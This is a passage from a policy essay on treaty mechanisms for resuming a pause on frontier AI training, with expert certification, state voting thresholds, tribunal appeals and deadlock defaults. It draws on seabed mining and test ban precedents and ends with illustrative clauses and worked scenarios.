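Pew supported the instruction and argued, with good reason, that without agreed rules the experts would have had to invent the standard as well as apply it, and the Council could hardly have overruled them. An AI panel would be in the same position if the resumption conditions were vague. But governments could also use such an instruction to stop a panel from ruling when they expected to dislike its answer, so an AI treaty should require the panel to decide every complete application.

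### When the states want to ignore a refusal

If nobody can override the panel, its most sceptical members gain the most power. For example, if five of its fifteen members can block a certificate, those five could keep demanding evidence that the treaty never mentioned, until their terms end or the states amend the treaty.

A supermajority override gives frustrated governments a lawful way to proceed. Under the seabed agreement, if the experts advise against a plan or make no recommendation, the Council may still approve it by a two-thirds vote, provided that no chamber has a majority against. The voting rules favour mining whether or not the experts recommend it. In a four-member chamber, it takes three votes to block approval of a plan the experts did not recommend, but only two to block rejection of one they did.

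A higher threshold would protect an AI pause against mistakes that states make independently, but it would give little protection against mistakes with a shared cause. Suppose an override needs thirty of forty votes. If each state independently has a 50% chance of wrongly supporting it, the override passes about once in 900 attempts. Now suppose intelligence services report a secret training project outside the treaty, and fear of losing the race raises each state's probability to 90%. The override then passes 99.8% of the time, so the supermajority offers almost no protection in the situation where the panel's refusal matters most. Large powers would also gain, since they could offer smaller ones access to the new models in return for the last few votes.

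#### Appealing to a court

A court can check whether the panel followed the treaty without taking over its technical work. Under the seabed agreement, disputes over a rejected plan go to the Law of the Sea convention's dispute procedures, but the clause does not mention plans that the Council approves. The test ban treaty is weaker because a dispute reaches the International Court of Justice only if both sides consent. A government that likes the existing result can refuse.

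The Authority's first contested cases came more than thirty years after it began work. In 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian mining firm, asked the United States, which is not a member of the Authority, to license it to mine in international waters, although the Authority controls mining there. The Authority then had its experts investigate possible breaches of its exploration contracts. In June 2026 one of the firm's subsidiaries sued the Authority, alleging a "breach of due process", and asked the court to stop the Authority from cancelling its contract, according to TerraDaily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator*.

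On 18 July, about six weeks after the tribunal announced the suit, the Seabed Disputes Chamber issued interim orders in this case and a parallel one, without deciding who was right. *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes the orders as the first judicial guidance on how the Authority should use its discretion while a case is pending.

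Six weeks is fast for an international court, so an AI tribunal could probably work to a short deadline. But interim orders that allowed training would be risky. A court can protect an exploration contract for a few months and later let the Authority cancel it, whereas a few months of training might produce the disputed model. An AI tribunal should therefore have no power to let training start while a case is pending.

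Appeals favour applicants that can afford years of litigation, and opponents could abuse them too if the treaty let them challenge a certificate. Indonesia's appeal shows that a case can stall when the court has no judges. An AI treaty therefore needs a default for each kind of appeal. If the tribunal misses its deadline, a refusal should stand, while a challenged certificate should still go to the states for a vote.

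### Whether silence should restart training

Defaults that favour approval make sense when a wrong approval does limited harm. If trade officials adopt a mistaken report, somebody pays the wrong tariff until governments settle the matter. Letting a chemical inspection proceed is usually the cautious choice, because an unnecessary inspection may expose some industrial secrets, but blocking a necessary one could leave weapons hidden. The test ban negotiators disagreed about whether inspections should proceed by default, partly because some governments feared that others would use them to gather intelligence.

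For AI training, approval by default would be the less cautious choice. Governments can stop a training run, but they may not be able to recover a finished model once someone has copied its weights. A state could let an unsound certificate take effect by failing to respond, which would affect people in every other country.

The main argument against continuing the pause during a deadlock is that states may leave a treaty they cannot change. Finke expects governments to be more likely to violate an agreement that gives them too little control. The risk of violation is especially high if members cannot physically halt each other's AI chips, because they would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. Treaty law also lets a state cite a fundamental change of circumstances as grounds for leaving, though only under narrow conditions. Finke thinks those conditions might be met if a country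 outside the agreement had a realistic chance of overtaking its members.

Japan left the whaling commission after decades of failed votes. Slow decisions can also weaken a treaty when every member stays, as may be happening with seabed mining. While the International Seabed Authority negotiated mining rules, The Metals Company turned to a government outside it. Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports that the Authority's Council delayed the rules again in July 2026.

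Both sides have a point, as some invented figures show. Suppose one certificate in nine is wrong, as with the panel alone in the earlier example. If a deadlock restarts training, the risk of a false resumption is 11%. If a deadlock extends the pause, suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a major state leaves the treaty and trains without safeguards, and count that as equally bad. That risk reaches 10% after two years and 14% after three, so the pause is safer for a little over two years and riskier after that.

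These figures support a deadline for voting rather than automatic approval. A treaty can keep the pause as the default but require states to hold a recorded vote by a fixed date, and to vote again if they reach no decision. Opponents could still vote no every time, but they couldn't prolong the pause by keeping the question off the agenda.

### Expiry, partial resumption and renewed suspension

A permission that a developer is already using needs a different expiry rule from a certificate still awaiting a vote. The permission should end unless the panel finds that the conditions still hold. The seabed agreement is a poor model for this rule. An exploration plan lasts fifteen years, and the contractor can then ask for extensions of up to five years each. The Council must grant one if the contractor tried in good faith but could not finish preparing for reasons beyond its control, or if market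 conditions do not yet justify mining. That is fair to a company that has spent years surveying the ocean floor, but a similar rule in an AI treaty would extend a developer's permission because of circumstances beyond its control, regardless of what evaluators had learned about its models.

A harder question is whether the states should vote again at each renewal. If every renewal needed 27 votes, 14 states could threaten to shut down the industry every year or two. The test ban treaty offers a compromise. Starting an inspection takes 30 votes, but after the inspectors' first progress report, the inspection continues unless a majority of the council, 26 members, votes to stop it. An AI treaty could similarly require 27 votes to raise the limit, then keep it at that level as long as the certificate is renewed, unless 21 states object.

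States could also approve less than the panel has certified. If the certificate covers 10²⁵ FLOP, they might agree on 3 × 10²⁴. A smaller step still allows some further training and produces evidence about the next step. Cautious governments may also accept it when they would reject the full increase. However, small steps can add up to a large increase that goes unnoticed, since ten increases of 26% multiply the limit by ten. The panel should therefore assess the total increase since its last full review as well as the latest step.

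If something goes wrong, the panel has to be able to stop training quickly. The test ban treaty gives inspectors a similar power. If they recommend ending an inspection, it ends unless two thirds of the council vote within 72 hours to continue. A strict two-key design could not include such an override, because states could then restart training against the panel's warning. Only the panel should be able to lift the suspension. Since a bare majority of experts could then interrupt an expensive training run, perhaps to a rival's advantage, the panel should have to publish its reasons promptly, and the developer should be able to appeal.

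### An illustrative set of clauses

The clauses below are illustrative, and no government has proposed them. They assume forty member states, a panel of fifteen and a current limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

1. A certificate needs eleven of the panel's fifteen votes. It names the highest training limit it covers and lasts twelve months. The panel may renew it after checking only what has changed.
2. Within 30 days, any fourteen states may return a certificate once, with written questions. The panel has 45 days to answer. If it doesn't, the certificate stands.
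3. The states must vote within the next 60 days, first on the certified limit and then on lower ones. A limit needs 27 votes to pass. Every state that does not vote in favour publishes its reasons.
4. If no limit passes, the pause continues and the states vote again after six months.
5. Nobody can override a refusal. The applicant or any ten states may appeal within 30 days on the ground that the panel misread the treaty or broke its procedure. A tribunal has 90 days to rule. If it cancels the refusal, the panel has 60 days to decide again, and training stays halted.
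6. Thirty states may change the resumption conditions. The change takes effect after twelve months, and resumption still needs a certificate and a vote.
7. A permission lasts eighteen months. It continues if the panel renews the certificate, unless 21 states object. Eight panel members can suspend it at once, and only the panel can lift the suspension.

#### The panel certifies and the states object

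The panel certifies a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. On day 30, fourteen states return the certificate with questions about the theft of model weights, and on day 75 the panel upholds its finding. The states vote by day 135. The full increase to 10²⁵ gets 23 votes and a limit of 5 × 10²⁴ gets 25, so both fail. A limit of 3 × 10²⁴ gets 28 votes and passes.

The objectors delayed the vote by 45 days and won a lower limit, but they could not avoid voting. If the lowest limit had failed too, the next vote would have come around day 315, before the certificate expired.

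#### The panel refuses and the states want to resume

This time nine experts vote for a certificate, two short of the threshold, and six vote against. Thirty-two states want to resume training anyway. They appeal on day 30, arguing that the panel should have counted a year of alignment research from before the pause. On day 120 the tribunal agrees and cancels the refusal. The panel counts the extra year but refuses again on day 180, because the developer's defences against theft are too weak.

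The 32 states have enough votes to relax the condition on theft, but the change would not take effect until about day 545, and the developer would then need a new certificate. Twelve months is also the notice period for withdrawal in the draft by Scher and colleagues. If this treaty had the same notice period, a government would gain no time by leaving the treaty instead of amending it.

Clause 6 is the weakest part of this design. Thirty frightened governments could write conditions so easy to meet that a certificate would mean little. The delay gives them a year to reconsider and the panel time to warn the public, but it cannot stop a majority that does not change its mind.

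#### The states deadlock

The panel certifies, nobody returns the certificate, and the states vote on day 90. Twenty vote in favour of every limit, five vote against and fifteen abstain, so the pause continues. The states vote again around day 270 with the same result, and the certificate expires on day 365 unless the panel renews it.

The clauses do not break this deadlock, but they make each of the fifteen abstaining governments explain itself twice in a year, and supporters need to persuade only seven of them. A quick renewal would also spare the developer from starting again.

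The United States and China would probably each want a veto as well. If both had one, and each still approved 90% of sound certificates, the chance that a sound certificate passed would fall from over 99.9% to about 81%. Negotiators might have to accept this, because if either country refused to join the treaty, many of the largest training runs would be outside the pause.
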